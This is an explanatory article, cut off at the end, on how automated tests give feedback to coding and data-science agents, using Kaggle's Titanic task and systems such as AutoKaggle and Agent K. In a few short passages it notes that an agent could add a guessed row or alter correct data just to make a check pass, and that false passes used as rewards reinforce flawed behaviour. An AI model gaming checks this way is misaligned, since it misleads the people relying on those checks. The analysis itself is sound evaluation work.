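# General-purpose and task-specific tests as feedback for coding agents, and how automated validation fails

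## Automatic checks as feedback for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code in a loop and sees the results of each run. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and build software, and data scientists use them to clean tables and train predictive models. Agents can write code faster than anyone can read it, so the people who run them usually rely on checks. A check is an automatic test whose result goes back to the agent or determines whether its output counts as finished. Some checks are the same for every task, while others test the requirements of a particular task, and the two kinds catch different faults.

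*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model asks to run a command, the program runs it, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, and control returns to the user.

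According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, an agent with no check to run stops when the work looks done, even if it is wrong, and the user then has to notice every mistake. The guide recommends supplying something that returns a signal the agent can read: a test suite, the exit code of a build, or a script that compares the output with a stored reference.

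### A running case: the Titanic files

The website Kaggle hosts data-science competitions and scores entries against hidden answers. In one, entrants predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. Li, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoKaggle*, used this competition as a case study for their system, in which several language-model agents divide the work of a competition.

The agents start with three files. The training file describes 891 passengers and records whether each survived. The test file describes another 418 passengers but omits whether they survived. The third file is a sample submission in the format Kaggle accepts. It has a header and 418 rows, with the columns `PassengerId` and `Survived`, where 1 means the passenger survived and 0 means the passenger died. Kaggle scores the entry by accuracy, the percentage of predictions that are correct.

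In the raw training file, 177 passengers have no age, 687 have no cabin number and two have no port of embarkation. The cleaning code that AutoKaggle generated replaced missing ages with the median age and missing ports with the most common port, removed the cabin column, and saved each cleaned file. Later phases built a model from the cleaned tables and wrote the submission file. So there are two kinds of output to check, a cleaned table and a submission, and the agent has no correct answer to compare either one with.

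### Unit tests for code and for data

The usual automatic check in ordinary software is the unit test. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for programming, defines unit testing as validating the smallest executable parts of a program, such as functions or classes. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) explains that the tester isolates a component from the rest of the program, gives it chosen inputs and compares its behaviour with what is expected. For example, a unit test for a function that fills missing ages with the median could supply the ages 20, 30 and 70 and one blank, and require the blank to become 30. If the programmer had used the mean by mistake, the function would fill in 40 and the test would fail.

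That works because the tester chose a small input and could work out the answer by hand. Nobody has done so for the whole Titanic table. A data unit test instead lists conditions that any acceptable table must meet. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) defines it as a set of constraints, C = {c₁, …, cₙ}, that rejects a table if any one of them is violated. Typical constraints limit the number of missing values, forbid duplicates or set a range for a column. Constraints can also be conditional. One of the paper's examples requires a column to be at least 99% filled in rows where a second column exceeds ten. Companies run data unit tests on tables with billions of rows, so the tests rely on totals and proportions that take little computation.

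Many of these conditions concern the schema, which is the expected names, types and arrangement of a table's columns. The Titanic submission satisfies its schema if it has two columns, `PassengerId` and `Survived`, and `Survived` holds whole numbers. Other conditions concern data integrity, which is the absence of faults such as missing values, duplicate rows or identifiers that do not match across files. A submission that lists one passenger twice and omits another has poor integrity even though its schema is correct.

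Companies developed data unit tests for data that arrives from another system, and when a test fails, an engineer repairs the data. A coding agent tests a table that its own code has just produced, so a failed test usually points to a fault in that code, and the agent revises the code.

### Code that runs, output with the right form, output that is right

The weakest check is whether the agent's code runs to the end without an error. Li and colleagues warn that code can pass this check and still be incorrect, and that an unnoticed logic error in the cleaning phase can carry over into the features and then the model. A stricter check is whether the output has the right form: the file exists, a program can open it, the columns have the expected names, and no rows are missing. An even stricter check is whether the output is correct, meaning that the code did what the task asked.

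Output can meet the first two demands and still fail the third badly. Suppose the agent's code swaps the labels, writing 1 for passengers who died and 0 for survivors. The script finishes normally. The submission has 418 rows, both columns are named correctly, every passenger appears once and every prediction is a 0 or a 1. But the swap would reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 20%.

Correctness is less clearly defined for a prediction than for a median. Nobody expects a model to be correct about every passenger, and an entry can follow the instructions and still score poorly because its model is weak. Most pass-or-fail checks test only whether the code carried out the task as set. A numerical score is better suited to measuring how well the model predicts, because that is a matter of degree.

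### General-purpose and task-specific checks

A general-purpose, or task-agnostic, check is written once and applied unchanged to every task. AutoKaggle runs a fixed set of these checks after the cleaning phase. They require, among other things, that both cleaned files exist, that neither contains duplicate rows or missing values, and that both have the same columns except for the target, the column to predict. None of these requirements is specific to ships or passengers, so Li and colleagues could run the same tests on competitions about house prices and bank customers.

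A task-specific check tests whether the output meets the requirements of one task. About 38% of the passengers in the Titanic training file survived, so a person setting up the loop might require the predicted share of survivors to be between 25% and 50%. If the labels were swapped, the share would probably be near 62%, and the output would fail the check. This check would be useless for predicting house prices. Even for the Titanic task, it assumes that the 418 passengers in the test file resemble the 891 in the training file, and someone has to justify that assumption.

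The contrast between general-purpose and task-specific tests comes from Agent K, a data-science agent that Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024) evaluated on 81 Kaggle competitions in *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*. They wrote its tests by hand and kept them task-agnostic, accepting that this limited coverage. They conceded that the agent might pass every test and still set up a competition incorrectly. As future work, they proposed that the agent generate additional tests specific to each competition.

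The distinction between general-purpose and task-specific tests can blur, because the same test code can read a file that changes from task to task. AutoKaggle's submission tests open the sample submission and require the agent's file to have the same column names, row identifiers, numerical range and number of rows. They therefore enforce 418 rows and a column named `Survived` on Titanic, and 1,459 rows on House Prices, another of the eight competitions that Li and colleagues used, without any change to the code. These checks are general-purpose by the definition above, even though the requirements they enforce are specific to each task.

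How much such a check can catch depends on the reference file. A sample submission shows the format but contains no true answers, so the submission with the swapped labels would still pass. Comparing numerical ranges makes sense for a column of zeros and ones, but for house prices, a test that applied the rule literally would reject a sound prediction if it were higher than any price in the sample.

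The word "task-agnostic" is also ambiguous. Deequ, a data-testing library from Amazon, can suggest constraints for a dataset's columns based on statistics from a sample. These suggestions differ between datasets, whereas AutoKaggle's tests for duplicate rows are the same for every task. Chen and colleagues still class the suggestions as task-agnostic, because Deequ derives them from the data without considering the code that will use it. Two programs that read the same bookings table, one to send emails and one to train a model, would get the same suggested constraints even though they need different things from the table.

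### Four outcomes of a check

An output is either correct or flawed, and the checks either accept it or reject it, which gives four combinations.

| | The checks accept the output | The checks reject the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **The output is flawed** | False pass | Correct rejection |

Chen and colleagues write down the ideal for the case of incoming data. For a task T and a batch of data D, they set Valid(D) = 1 if T runs to completion on D and behaves as intended, and Valid(D) = 0 if T crashes, raises an exception or silently produces a wrong result. A perfect test C would accept exactly the valid batches:

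C(D) ⇔ Valid(D)

The same formula applies to a coding agent if D is the agent's output and Valid(D) is 1 when that output is correct and 0 when it is not. A false pass occurs when C accepts D but Valid(D) is 0, and a false alarm occurs when C rejects D but Valid(D) is 1. The loop receives only the result of C, not Valid(D), so it cannot directly detect either error.

The submission with swapped labels is a false pass under AutoKaggle's submission tests. The test for missing values could raise a false alarm over the cabin column, which is blank for 687 of the 891 training passengers. Some learning algorithms accept blanks and can treat them as a category of their own, so an agent planning to use one might sensibly leave the column as it is. The test would still reject the cleaned table, and the agent would have to fill the blanks or delete the column. Either change might discard information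 that the model could have used.

Reducing one of these two errors tends to increase the other. Chen and colleagues observe that automatically suggested constraints produce false alarms when they are too strict, which tires the engineers who have to respond, and miss domain-specific errors when they are too general. Widening the permitted share of Titanic survivors from 25–50% to 10–90% would make a false alarm very unlikely, but the check would then miss the swapped labels.

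### One check, used for repair, as a gate or as a reward

Suppose the agent's submission has 417 rows where the sample has 418, and the row-count check fails. The next step depends on how the person who built the loop connected the check.

The check can serve as an error message. The agent reads that the file has 417 rows instead of 418, looks for the step that dropped a passenger's row, changes the code and runs the check again. The wording matters because a bare "fail" would leave the agent to guess which of several requirements the file had missed. Agent K's environment stores the text of each failed test in the agent's memory for the next attempt.

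The check can also serve as a gate that holds back the output or the agent until the check passes. AutoKaggle moves to its next phase only when the current phase has passed its tests. In Claude Code, a user can attach a script that prevents the agent from ending its turn while the check fails, although the program overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. A gate can work without the agent repairing anything. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), which presents a tool for generating data unit tests, describes a pipeline that forwards a batch of data if every constraint holds. If one fails, the pipeline quarantines the batch and alerts engineers, who fix the data by hand.

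Many systems use the same check both to guide repairs and to decide whether to accept the work, so the two uses are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a page from the company's training course, distinguishes them by timing. The feedback loop runs as often as the work requires, and the final check runs after the agent's session treats the work as done. The page suggests giving the final check to a fresh session, so that the assumptions behind the code do not bias the verdict.

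Finally, the check can serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The row-count check might give 0 to the file with 417 rows and 1 to a file with 418. In Agent K, a failed test instead changes the stored text that the model receives on the next attempt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

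A false pass does more harm in training than in repair or at a gate. In repair, the agent gets no error report and leaves the fault in place. At a gate, one flawed table or submission goes through to the next step. In training, the false pass rewards the behaviour that produced the flawed output, so the model becomes more likely to repeat that behaviour on tasks the check's author never saw.

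## Setting up the loop of running, checking and repairing

Agent K and AutoKaggle both run generated code, test the output and send any failure back to a language model. *VDSAgents* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another data-science system that uses the same loop. The systems differ mainly in how much work the agent has to redo after a failed test and in what happens when repairs keep failing.

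### Agent K tests every stage

Before Agent K trains a model, it sets up its work on the competition in stages. It downloads the files, summarises the competition's web page and writes code that sorts the data into tables. For Titanic, one table would hold the inputs, such as age and ticket class, and another would hold the target, `Survived`. Each table needs an `id` column so that later code can match the rows. The agent also writes code to convert the target into a form a model can use, compute the competition's metric and format the submission.

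Each of these coding stages has its own test. For a table of training images, the test loads the file, checks for an `id` column and at least one row, and raises an error if any image path is invalid. If the test fails, the agent retries the stage using the stored error message and the failed code. Grosnit and colleagues split the retry into three requests to the model. The model analyses the error, writes a new plan that takes past analyses into account, and writes code to follow it. The environment then runs the new code inside the test and moves to the next stage if the code passes.

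A table can pass its own test and still be incompatible with other tables. Suppose the input table identifies Titanic passengers by number and the target table identifies them by name. Both tables have a complete `id` column, but no program could match their rows.

Agent K checks for this kind of fault with meta-unit tests, which test whether the outputs of several stages work together. Once the agent has produced all the tables and conversion code for the training data, a meta-unit test tries to build a data loader, an object that joins the tables and passes examples to a model in batches. It then tries to load one batch. If this fails, the agent returns to the start of that group of stages and has to work out from the error which code to change.

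An inner loop repeats one stage until its test passes, and an outer loop repeats a group of stages until the meta-unit test passes. Every loop has a retry limit, and if the agent reaches it, the program ends the run with an error. In the published pseudocode, the code for the metric and the submission format is outside the outer loops, so during setup only that code's own tests can catch a fault in it.

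### AutoKaggle repairs the code, then revises the plan

AutoKaggle divides a competition into six phases and gives the agents different jobs. The Planner writes a plan for the phase, and the Developer turns it into code as follows:

1. The Developer generates a script from the plan and the record of earlier phases.
2. The system runs the script. If it crashes, the Developer uses the error message to repair it, and the system runs it again.
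3. If the script finishes, the system runs the tests for that phase. If any test fails, the Developer repairs the script and returns to step 2.
4. The loop ends when every test passes or the Developer has used up its attempts, which Li and colleagues limited to five.

The model repairs a script by locating the faulty segment, rewriting it and merging it back in. In one example, a script crashed because it tried to save files to a folder that did not exist. The repaired script created the folder first and also removed characters not allowed in file names.

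After three attempts, the Developer reviews the errors. If they are similar, the model may be unable to fix the fault, and the Developer can discard the script and write a new one. In the published pseudocode, however, the error history contains only crashes, so a script that runs but fails the same test five times would never trigger a rewrite.

If the Developer runs out of attempts, AutoKaggle repeats the phase with a new plan. An agent called the Reviewer compiles the reasons for the failed tests, and the Planner tries to address them. This helps when the code correctly follows a bad plan. For example, if the plan says to keep the Titanic cabin column with its blanks, every script that follows it will fail the test for missing values, but a new plan can drop the column. AutoKaggle can try each phase up to three times, with up to five debugging attempts each time, and the whole run fails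 if the third try does.

### VDSAgents returns a structured result

VDSAgents runs seven tests on a cleaned table. Each test returns its name, whether it passed, and a message. For the raw Titanic training file, the result could be `test_missing_values`, false, and "Cabin: 77% missing". If a test fails or the script crashes, a debugging tool identifies the error, suggests a repair and returns corrected code. The system allows three retries by default. If all three fail, it asks a person to intervene or returns to the original planning state.

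Jiang and colleagues' pseudocode for the cleaning stage is more drastic. When a test fails, the system deletes both the cleaned table and the code that produced it, then cleans the raw data again. This discards any parts of the script that worked, but it also removes an old file that the next tests could check by mistake. For example, the first attempt might save its table in the right folder and the second in the wrong one. If the old table were still there, the tests would open it and return a result for code that the agent had already replaced.

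### Where to put the gates

Testing early is useful mainly because failures then appear close to their cause. Suppose AutoKaggle's cleaning code drops one of the 418 passengers in the Titanic test file. None of its cleaning tests counts the rows, so the missing passenger goes unnoticed until the last phase, when a test compares the submission with the sample.

By then AutoKaggle can't repair the cleaning script, where the fault is, because its published algorithm never returns to an earlier phase. The Developer would have to work around the missing row in the modelling script. Checking the exact row count after cleaning would have caught the error where it happened. Agent K's meta-unit tests can instead send the agent back several stages, but the agent may then have to repeat work that was already correct.

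Testing too early causes false alarms. For example, an unfinished table may contain blanks that the next step is meant to fill. *GRACE-DS* (2026) describes an environment for data-science agents that deals with this by activating checks according to the phase of the work. The check for missing values starts only once the agent can construct features, the columns that a model uses as inputs. Other checks apply from the beginning, including those for code that fails to run and for leakage, where a model trains on information it should not have.

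Someone also has to decide which checks should block the work. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 checks on the output of a deployed generative agent. For each check, Xu subtracted the share of acceptable builds it flagged from the share of broken builds it flagged. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two checks had a difference distinguishable from zero. Three never flagged anything in the sample, which is not a reason to delete them, since they might still catch a rare fault, but gives little reason to use them as gates. A check that flags good and bad output equally often would waste repair attempts.

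### What an error message should contain

When a script crashes, Python writes the error message. Li and colleagues counted 149 errors during AutoKaggle's runs. The most common were value errors (49), where an input had the wrong type or range, and key errors (44), where the code looked up an entry that did not exist. The message for a key error normally includes the missing entry and the line that looked it up, which gives the model a good place to start.

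A failed test on a finished file is different, because the message contains only what the test's author put there. A message that the submission has 417 rows instead of 418 is useful, but listing the missing passenger's number would be more useful, since the agent could then trace that passenger through the earlier tables. The drawback is that the agent could also just add a row for that passenger with a guessed prediction, which would make the test pass without fixing the code that lost the passenger.

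Rejections sometimes come with no explanation. Across tens of thousands of builds scored by an automated judge, Xu found that 32.5% of the rejections had no recorded issue. That may be tolerable for a gate that only discards bad output, but an agent in a repair loop can do little with an unexplained rejection.

The result also needs to show when a check did not run. VDSAgents records only whether a test passed, so a programmer who copied its format would have to decide what to enter for a skipped test. Entering a pass would be a mistake, because a skipped check can be strong evidence that something is wrong. In four sets of runs, Xu found that the system skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but on only one of 972 acceptable builds, and the recorded reason was always that the build was unsafe to probe.

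### When to stop

Without a limit, a repair loop can run forever. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of repair loops in software engineering, points out that one repair can introduce a new fault, so the code may alternate between broken versions. It also notes that developers often choose a small limit without empirical justification.

AutoKaggle and VDSAgents were both tested with different limits on debugging attempts. When Li and colleagues allowed no debugging, AutoKaggle succeeded only once, on the Titanic competition. Allowing five attempts per phase greatly improved the completion rate, and ten improved it further. They report that performance levelled off between 10 and 15 attempts, although their description of the experiment lists only limits of 0, 5 and 10. They attribute the plateau to some complex errors that the agent cannot resolve by itself, however many attempts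 it gets.

Jiang and colleagues varied the limit and measured the share of runs that produced a valid output. They used two datasets, one about online shopping and one about house prices in Ames, Iowa.

| Maximum repair attempts | Online Shopping | Ames Housing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 71% | 63% |
| 3 | 100% | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The first few repairs clearly matter here. The differences lower down the table are much less certain, because the experimenters repeated each setting only until they had five valid outputs. A rate of 83% means five valid runs out of six, and 100% means five out of five, so the apparent improvement on Ames Housing between four and five attempts is a difference of one failed run.

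Studies of short programming problems also find that most of the benefit comes from the early attempts. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reviews several debugging systems, including LDB, whose developers allowed it up to 20 attempts on HumanEval, a set of small coding problems. The last 15 attempts together added only 2.4% to the results. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that the benefit of each further attempt decayed exponentially. By the third attempt, a GPT-4 model was gaining almost nothing, while a much smaller Qwen model was still gaining at the fifth.

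A simple calculation shows why the gains level off. Suppose a share u of faults is beyond the model, and each attempt has probability p of fixing any other fault. After n attempts, the expected share of faults repaired is:

(1 − u) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

If the model cannot repair 20% of faults (u) and each attempt has a 50% chance of repairing any of the others (p), it repairs 40% of all faults after one attempt, 70% after three and 77.5% after five. More attempts cannot raise the total above 80%. Real faults vary in difficulty, and attempts are not independent, but the formula distinguishes faults the model has failed to repair by chance, where more attempts help, from faults it cannot repair at all.

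These cases are hard to tell apart while the loop is running. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gives an example of each from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On one HumanEval problem, the model's code failed with assertion errors three times before the third repair succeeded. On another, all five versions failed with assertion errors. After three failures, the two cases would have looked much the same. AutoKaggle's rule of rewriting the script when errors repeat is reasonable, but it would sometimes discard a script that was one repair away from working.

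Attempt limits from short coding problems may also be too low for data science. A long script can contain several faults, and a crash near the top hides any faults below it. The agent might need five attempts to fix five errors, making progress each time. That could explain why AutoKaggle was still improving between five and ten attempts. A sensible limit depends on the model and the length of the task, and the best way to choose one is to record how many runs succeed at each attempt. Extra attempts also give a flawed output more chances to pass the checks, so the limit with the highest completion rate is not necessarily the best.

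It also matters what the agent does when it reaches the limit. Ending the run, as Agent K does during setup, uses the fewest resources. The agent can also try a new plan if the old one might be at fault, or ask a person, who may notice that the test itself is wrong. In its later phase, Agent K builds a tree of complete programs. It debugs any one program for at most three rounds and can work on a different one instead.

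### How much the tests helped AutoKaggle

The most direct evidence that such tests help comes from an ablation experiment in which Li and colleagues ran AutoKaggle with and without its unit tests on four competitions, with five trials of each.

| Competition | Completion without tests | Completion with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0 | 0.80 |
| House Prices | 0.20 | 0.80 |
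| Academic Success | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.85 |

With the tests, 17 of 20 runs finished, compared with two of 20 without them. Li and colleagues conclude that data-science agents need comprehensive unit tests to ensure that their code is logical and achieves the aims of each phase.

The difference is too large to be due to luck, but four competitions are a small sample of data-science tasks, and all four used tabular data. The bigger problem is that the experiment counted a run as complete if it produced a submission that Kaggle could accept and score. AutoKaggle's final tests already enforce much of the format that Kaggle needs, so we would expect an agent that had to pass them to produce more valid submissions.

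This means that the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Li and colleagues draw. It shows that the tests helped the agent finish with a usable file, but not that they improved the predictions. The result is still not circular, because Kaggle evaluates the submissions independently of AutoKaggle.

The published scores for Titanic show no sign that tests greatly improved the accuracy of successful runs. Li and colleagues report a comprehensive score, which is the average of the completion rate and the predictive performance of the successful runs. Without tests, the comprehensive score was 0.478 and the completion rate was 0.20, so the predictive performance must have been 0.756, though this figure comes from a single successful run and cannot support a precise comparison. With tests, the same calculation gives 0.776. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that more repair attempts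 in VDSAgents increased the share of valid outputs while prediction quality stayed relatively stable.

The completion rate of 0.10 is also a poor guide to how agents in general perform without such tests. Li and colleagues compared AutoKaggle with AIDE, another data-science agent, using GPT-4o for both. AIDE produced valid submissions in 65% of its trials on these four competitions without AutoKaggle's phase-by-phase tests. One likely reason is that AIDE writes and refines the whole solution as a single script, as Grosnit and colleagues note. AutoKaggle passes files from phase to phase, which creates more opportunities for a bad file to disrupt later work. Its tests may partly compensate for this weakness in its design.

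The high completion rate also depended on AutoKaggle's library of prewritten functions, which its agents use for jobs such as filling missing values. In a separate ablation on the same competitions, Li and colleagues kept the tests but removed the library, and completion fell from 0.85 to 0.58. With only the data-cleaning functions, it was 0.88. Adding the feature-engineering functions reduced it to 0.65, which they attribute to the complexity of those functions and the difficulty of debugging code that used them. So a loop with good tests can still fail because code that uses its tools is hard to repair.

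The 0.85 figure is open to doubt. When Jiang and colleagues ran AutoKaggle with GPT-4o on nine datasets, only 53.4% of the runs produced valid output. Most of those datasets differed from the ones Li and colleagues used, but both studies included Titanic. Li and colleagues reported five successes in five trials on it, while Jiang and colleagues needed nine trials to get five successes. Jiang and colleagues were testing AutoKaggle as a competitor to their own system, so they had less reason to make it perform well. Still, someone setting up AutoKaggle for the first time should probably not expect an 85% completion rate.

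### Evidence from newer systems

AutoKaggle's ablation used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models write better code, so they might gain less from the same tests, or they might make better use of the error messages and gain more. No one appears to have published a repeat of the ablation with a current model, and the closest experiments from 2026 answer somewhat different questions.

*Fail Loudly* (2026) disabled a data-analysis agent's runtime checks, feedback and internal repair, and measured the effect on three benchmarks. Performance dropped most on DABStep, which requires analyses with several steps. That fits the idea that checks matter most when an early mistake can spread. But because the experiment removed all three at once, it cannot separate the value of the checks from the value of having another attempt.

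*SPOQ* (2026) tested a system in which several agents work on software projects. On four tasks, the average test pass rate was 91.25% with no validation and 95% when the system validated and corrected the code. It rose to 99.75% when the system also validated the plan before writing any code. This suggests that it can be useful to validate the plan before coding, which none of AutoKaggle's unit tests do.

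The measure has a similar weakness to AutoKaggle's completion rate, though. When the experimenters repeated the study with a different provider's model, the pass rate was zero in both weaker settings because the agents wrote no tests. The full system wrote tests on three of the four tasks and scored 53.33. Some of the improvement therefore came from having tests at all, rather than from better software.

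*Fail Loudly* also shows that agents with high completion rates can produce low-quality work. On one set of data-science tasks, the agent Data Interpreter had a completion rate of 84.8%, almost the same as AutoKaggle's, but its overall score was only 28.6. DA-Agent completed 90% and scored 43.6.

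## Writing checks that apply to every task

The writer of a general-purpose check does not know what future tables will describe, so the check can rely only on what most tasks share: files, columns, rows and, in a competition, a sample submission. Li and colleagues based AutoKaggle's tests on problems they had seen while running AutoKaggle and two simpler baselines. Many of the tests are only a few lines long, and people can easily assume that a pass proves more than it does.

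### The file exists and opens

AutoKaggle's cleaning tests check that `cleaned_train.csv` and `cleaned_test.csv` exist and can be read as tables. The tests can pass even if the files are left over from an earlier attempt.

A test that only checks whether a file can be read as a CSV is easy to pass, because a CSV file is just text with commas between the values. Pandas, the Python library that most of these systems use for tables, will open a file containing the single line "Process finished" as a table with one column and no rows. Agent K's requirement of at least one row would catch that. AutoKaggle has a test in its feature-engineering phase that requires the data to exceed a size threshold. But one threshold has to suit every task, and the training sets in the competitions that Li and colleagues chose range from 371 rows to about 165,000. A threshold low enough for the smallest would probably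 still accept the largest after a bug had deleted 99% of its rows.

### Column names and types

Agent K's test for a table of training images is a good example of a schema check. It requires an `id` column, at least one row, valid image paths and known file extensions, and it checks for empty and duplicated columns.

A pass means that every row leads to an image file, but not necessarily the right one. In one competition that Grosnit and colleagues used, each of the 1,584 leaf pictures is named after its identifier, but a table that paired leaf 226 with `342.jpg` would still pass. The test still catches many faults. When Agent K reached this stage, it succeeded 77.8% of the time, a lower rate than at most other stages, which Grosnit and colleagues attribute to the complicated folders in image competitions.

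Types are harder to check in a CSV file because the format doesn't store them. AutoKaggle's cleaning code converted `Survived` to text before saving the table, yet the next phase included `Survived` in its correlations between numerical columns because pandas had read the zeros and ones as numbers. A type check on a CSV file therefore tests whether every entry can be read as the expected type. This is useful because one stray "unknown" can cause a whole column of numbers to be read as text. But loading the file can also change values. For example, the identifier `00123` can become 123, which no longer matches the same identifier in another file.

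### Row counts

No fixed row count suits every task, but a check can compare the test file's row count before and after cleaning. The two counts should match, because each test row needs a prediction. The training table can lose rows, since deleting incomplete ones is a legitimate choice there. Institut Pasteur's course exercise *Classification on Titanic Data set* deletes rows with blanks from both tables, which reduces the training table from 916 rows to 726 and the test table from 393 to 319. In a competition entry, deleting those test rows would leave 74 passengers without a prediction.

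When two counts disagree, either could be wrong. In *inconsistent sample numbers*, a thread on the competition site AIcrowd, a competitor found 981 rows in a test file, but the scoring program required 980 predictions. The organisers had left out the header, so the program read the first row as column names. An agent that assumed 980 was correct would have deleted a row of data, even though the mistake was in the organisers' file.

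Equal counts also don't show that the contents are correct. *DSGym* (2026), a framework for testing data-science agents, includes a task that requires deleting Titanic passengers with no recorded cabin and filling missing ages with the median. One agent correctly reported 204 remaining rows, but it had calculated the median age before deleting the passengers, so it got 28 instead of 36.

### Missing values and duplicates

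A cleaned table passes AutoKaggle's test for missing values if no cell is read as blank, so a cell containing "Unknown" or an age of 999 passes.

AutoKaggle's test for duplicates compares whole rows, so it can miss a duplicated passenger. Suppose a Titanic submission lists passenger 892 twice, once with a prediction of 0 and once with a prediction of 1. The rows differ, so the test passes. Checking that each identifier appears only once would catch the error, but that requires specifying which column holds the identifiers.

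### Agreement between the training and test tables

AutoKaggle requires the cleaned training and test tables to have the same columns apart from the target, because a model can only use columns that exist in both. Passing this check shows that the column names match, but the values could still follow different conventions. If the code encodes women as 1 in the training table and as 0 in the test table, the model will treat every woman in the test table as a man.

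AutoKaggle's Titanic run contains a milder version of this problem. Its cleaning code processes the training and test tables separately, so it fills a blank age with the median of whichever table the passenger is in. The feature engineering plan also recommends encoding and scaling the tables separately, to prevent leakage. The usual practice is to fit the encoding and scaling on the training table and apply them to both, which prevents leakage without giving the same fare two different values.

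### Agreement with a sample submission

The sample submission is the most useful reference file because it lists the rows and columns that the competition expects. The following function resembles AutoKaggle's submission tests, without the comparison of numerical ranges, and works for any competition with one identifier column:

```python
import pandas as pd

def check_submission(path, sample_path, id_column):
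    sample = pd.read_csv(sample_path)
    output = pd.read_csv(path)  # stops with an error if unreadable
    if list(output.columns) != list(sample.columns):
        return [f"columns are {list(output.columns)}, "
                f"expected {list(sample.columns)}"]

    problems = []
    expected = set(sample[id_column])
    found = set(output[id_column])
    if expected - found:
        problems.append(f"missing identifiers: {expected - found}")
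    if found - expected:
        problems.append(f"unknown identifiers: {found - expected}")
    if output[id_column].duplicated().any():
        problems.append("some identifiers appear more than once")
    if output.isna().any().any():
        problems.append("some cells are blank")
    return problems
```

If the function returns an empty list for Titanic, the submission has the right columns, lists every passenger exactly once and has no blank predictions. The row count must then be correct too, so it doesn't need a separate test.

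The function accepts the passengers in any order, as the Titanic competition does. Other competitions are stricter. A thread on the competition site DrivenData, *What could possibly be going wrong with the submission?*, recommends checking that the rows and columns follow the order of the format file. Requiring the sample's order for every task would cause some false alarms, but the agent could easily fix them by reordering the table, which loses no data.

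The sample file can itself be wrong. A competitor called transfrom submitted the organiser's own sample file and the platform rejected it (*submission error*, a Hugging Face thread). The organiser apologised for not providing a working one.

### Rules and conventions

Some of these requirements follow from what the file is for. If a table lists an image that does not exist, no program can load that image, whatever the task. Other requirements describe what tables usually look like, so a correct output can violate them.

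| Requirement | A correct output that would fail |
|---|---|
| Every listed image path leads to a file | None |
| The submission has one row for each identifier | None, provided the list of identifiers is correct |
| The table has no blank cells | A house without a pool has no entry for pool quality |
| No two rows are identical | Two passengers have the same recorded details |
| Training and test tables have the same columns, apart from the target | Past bicycle hires include a breakdown by type of customer, which nobody knows for future hires |
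| Predictions stay within the sample's range | The sample contains placeholder values |

A check should stop the agent when it breaks a rule. When the agent departs from a convention, a warning is usually better, or a check that a person can switch off for one task. If a false alarm blocks the work, the agent will change correct data until the check passes.

### The cabin column

A rule against missing values can lead to the deletion of correct data. In AutoKaggle's Titanic run, the cleaning code passed the test for missing values by deleting the `Cabin` column, which is blank for 687 of the 891 training passengers and 327 of the 418 test passengers.

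The feature-engineering code still refers to `Cabin`. It creates a column called `CabinDeck` from the first letter of each cabin number, but if `Cabin` doesn't exist, it writes "Unknown" in every row. The new column therefore had no blanks but contained no information, and the modelling script dropped it along with the other text columns. AutoKaggle's final report describes the missing cabins as filled with the word "Missing", but the published cleaning code didn't do that.

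Deleting the column is defensible. *Universal Embeddings of Tabular Data* (2025), which tested a method for turning table rows into vectors, also left out `Cabin` because the vast majority of its cells were blank. But the pattern of blanks is informative. According to *DSGym*, the 204 passengers with a recorded cabin had a median age of 36, compared with 28 in the full table, so they were not a random selection.

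Passengers with a recorded cabin also seem to have been more likely to survive. *v3 Optimized (HasCabin + Title Split + Relaxed RF)*, a competitor's log of a Titanic entry, links a recorded cabin to first class and significantly higher survival, but gives no rates. The competitor added a `HasCabin` column, with 1 for a recorded cabin and 0 for a blank, and the entry's score rose from 0.780 to 0.789. The rise is weak evidence that the column helped, because the competitor also changed the model's settings and the grouping of passengers' titles.

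AutoKaggle probably lost less information than this suggests. *titanic data*, an automatically generated profile of a modified passenger table, shows a high correlation between having a recorded cabin and both class and fare. AutoKaggle kept the class and fare columns. In its own analysis, 63% of first-class passengers in the training file survived, compared with 47% in second class and 24% in third, so the model could still learn much of the same pattern from class.

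Cabin numbers may be more common for first class because of which records survived. Encyclopedia Titanica calls a passenger list found on the body of Herbert Cave, a steward in the first-class dining saloon, a vital source for cabin allocations. Nova Scotia Archives' *RMS Titanic Resource Guide* identifies it as a list of first-class passengers. If the training file's cabin numbers come mostly from that list, a blank often means only that no record of the passenger's cabin survived.

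An agent could have satisfied the same test with little extra work by adding `HasCabin` before deleting `Cabin`. To decide whether this is worthwhile, it can compare the rows that have a value with those that don't. *What is Hiding in Medicine's Dark Matter?* (2024) recommends this comparison for patient records, and also raises the question of whether some of the data should be missing. A test that rejects every blank fails even when a value should be missing.

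### Filling blanks and clipping ages

Filling in missing values can also change what a column means. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) concludes that the gaps in the Titanic data, including missing ages, are not distributed completely at random. AutoKaggle's documentation for its filling function warns that filling such gaps can introduce bias. The cleaning code still gave all 177 passengers in the training set whose age was unknown the median age of 28, without recording which ages it had filled in.

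This had a side effect on the next step, which limits extreme values. The code uses the interquartile range, the distance between the value a quarter of the way up the sorted column and the value three quarters of the way up. After the blanks were filled, these quartiles were 22 and 35, a distance of 13 years. The code replaced any age more than 1.5 times that distance outside the quartiles with the nearest limit:

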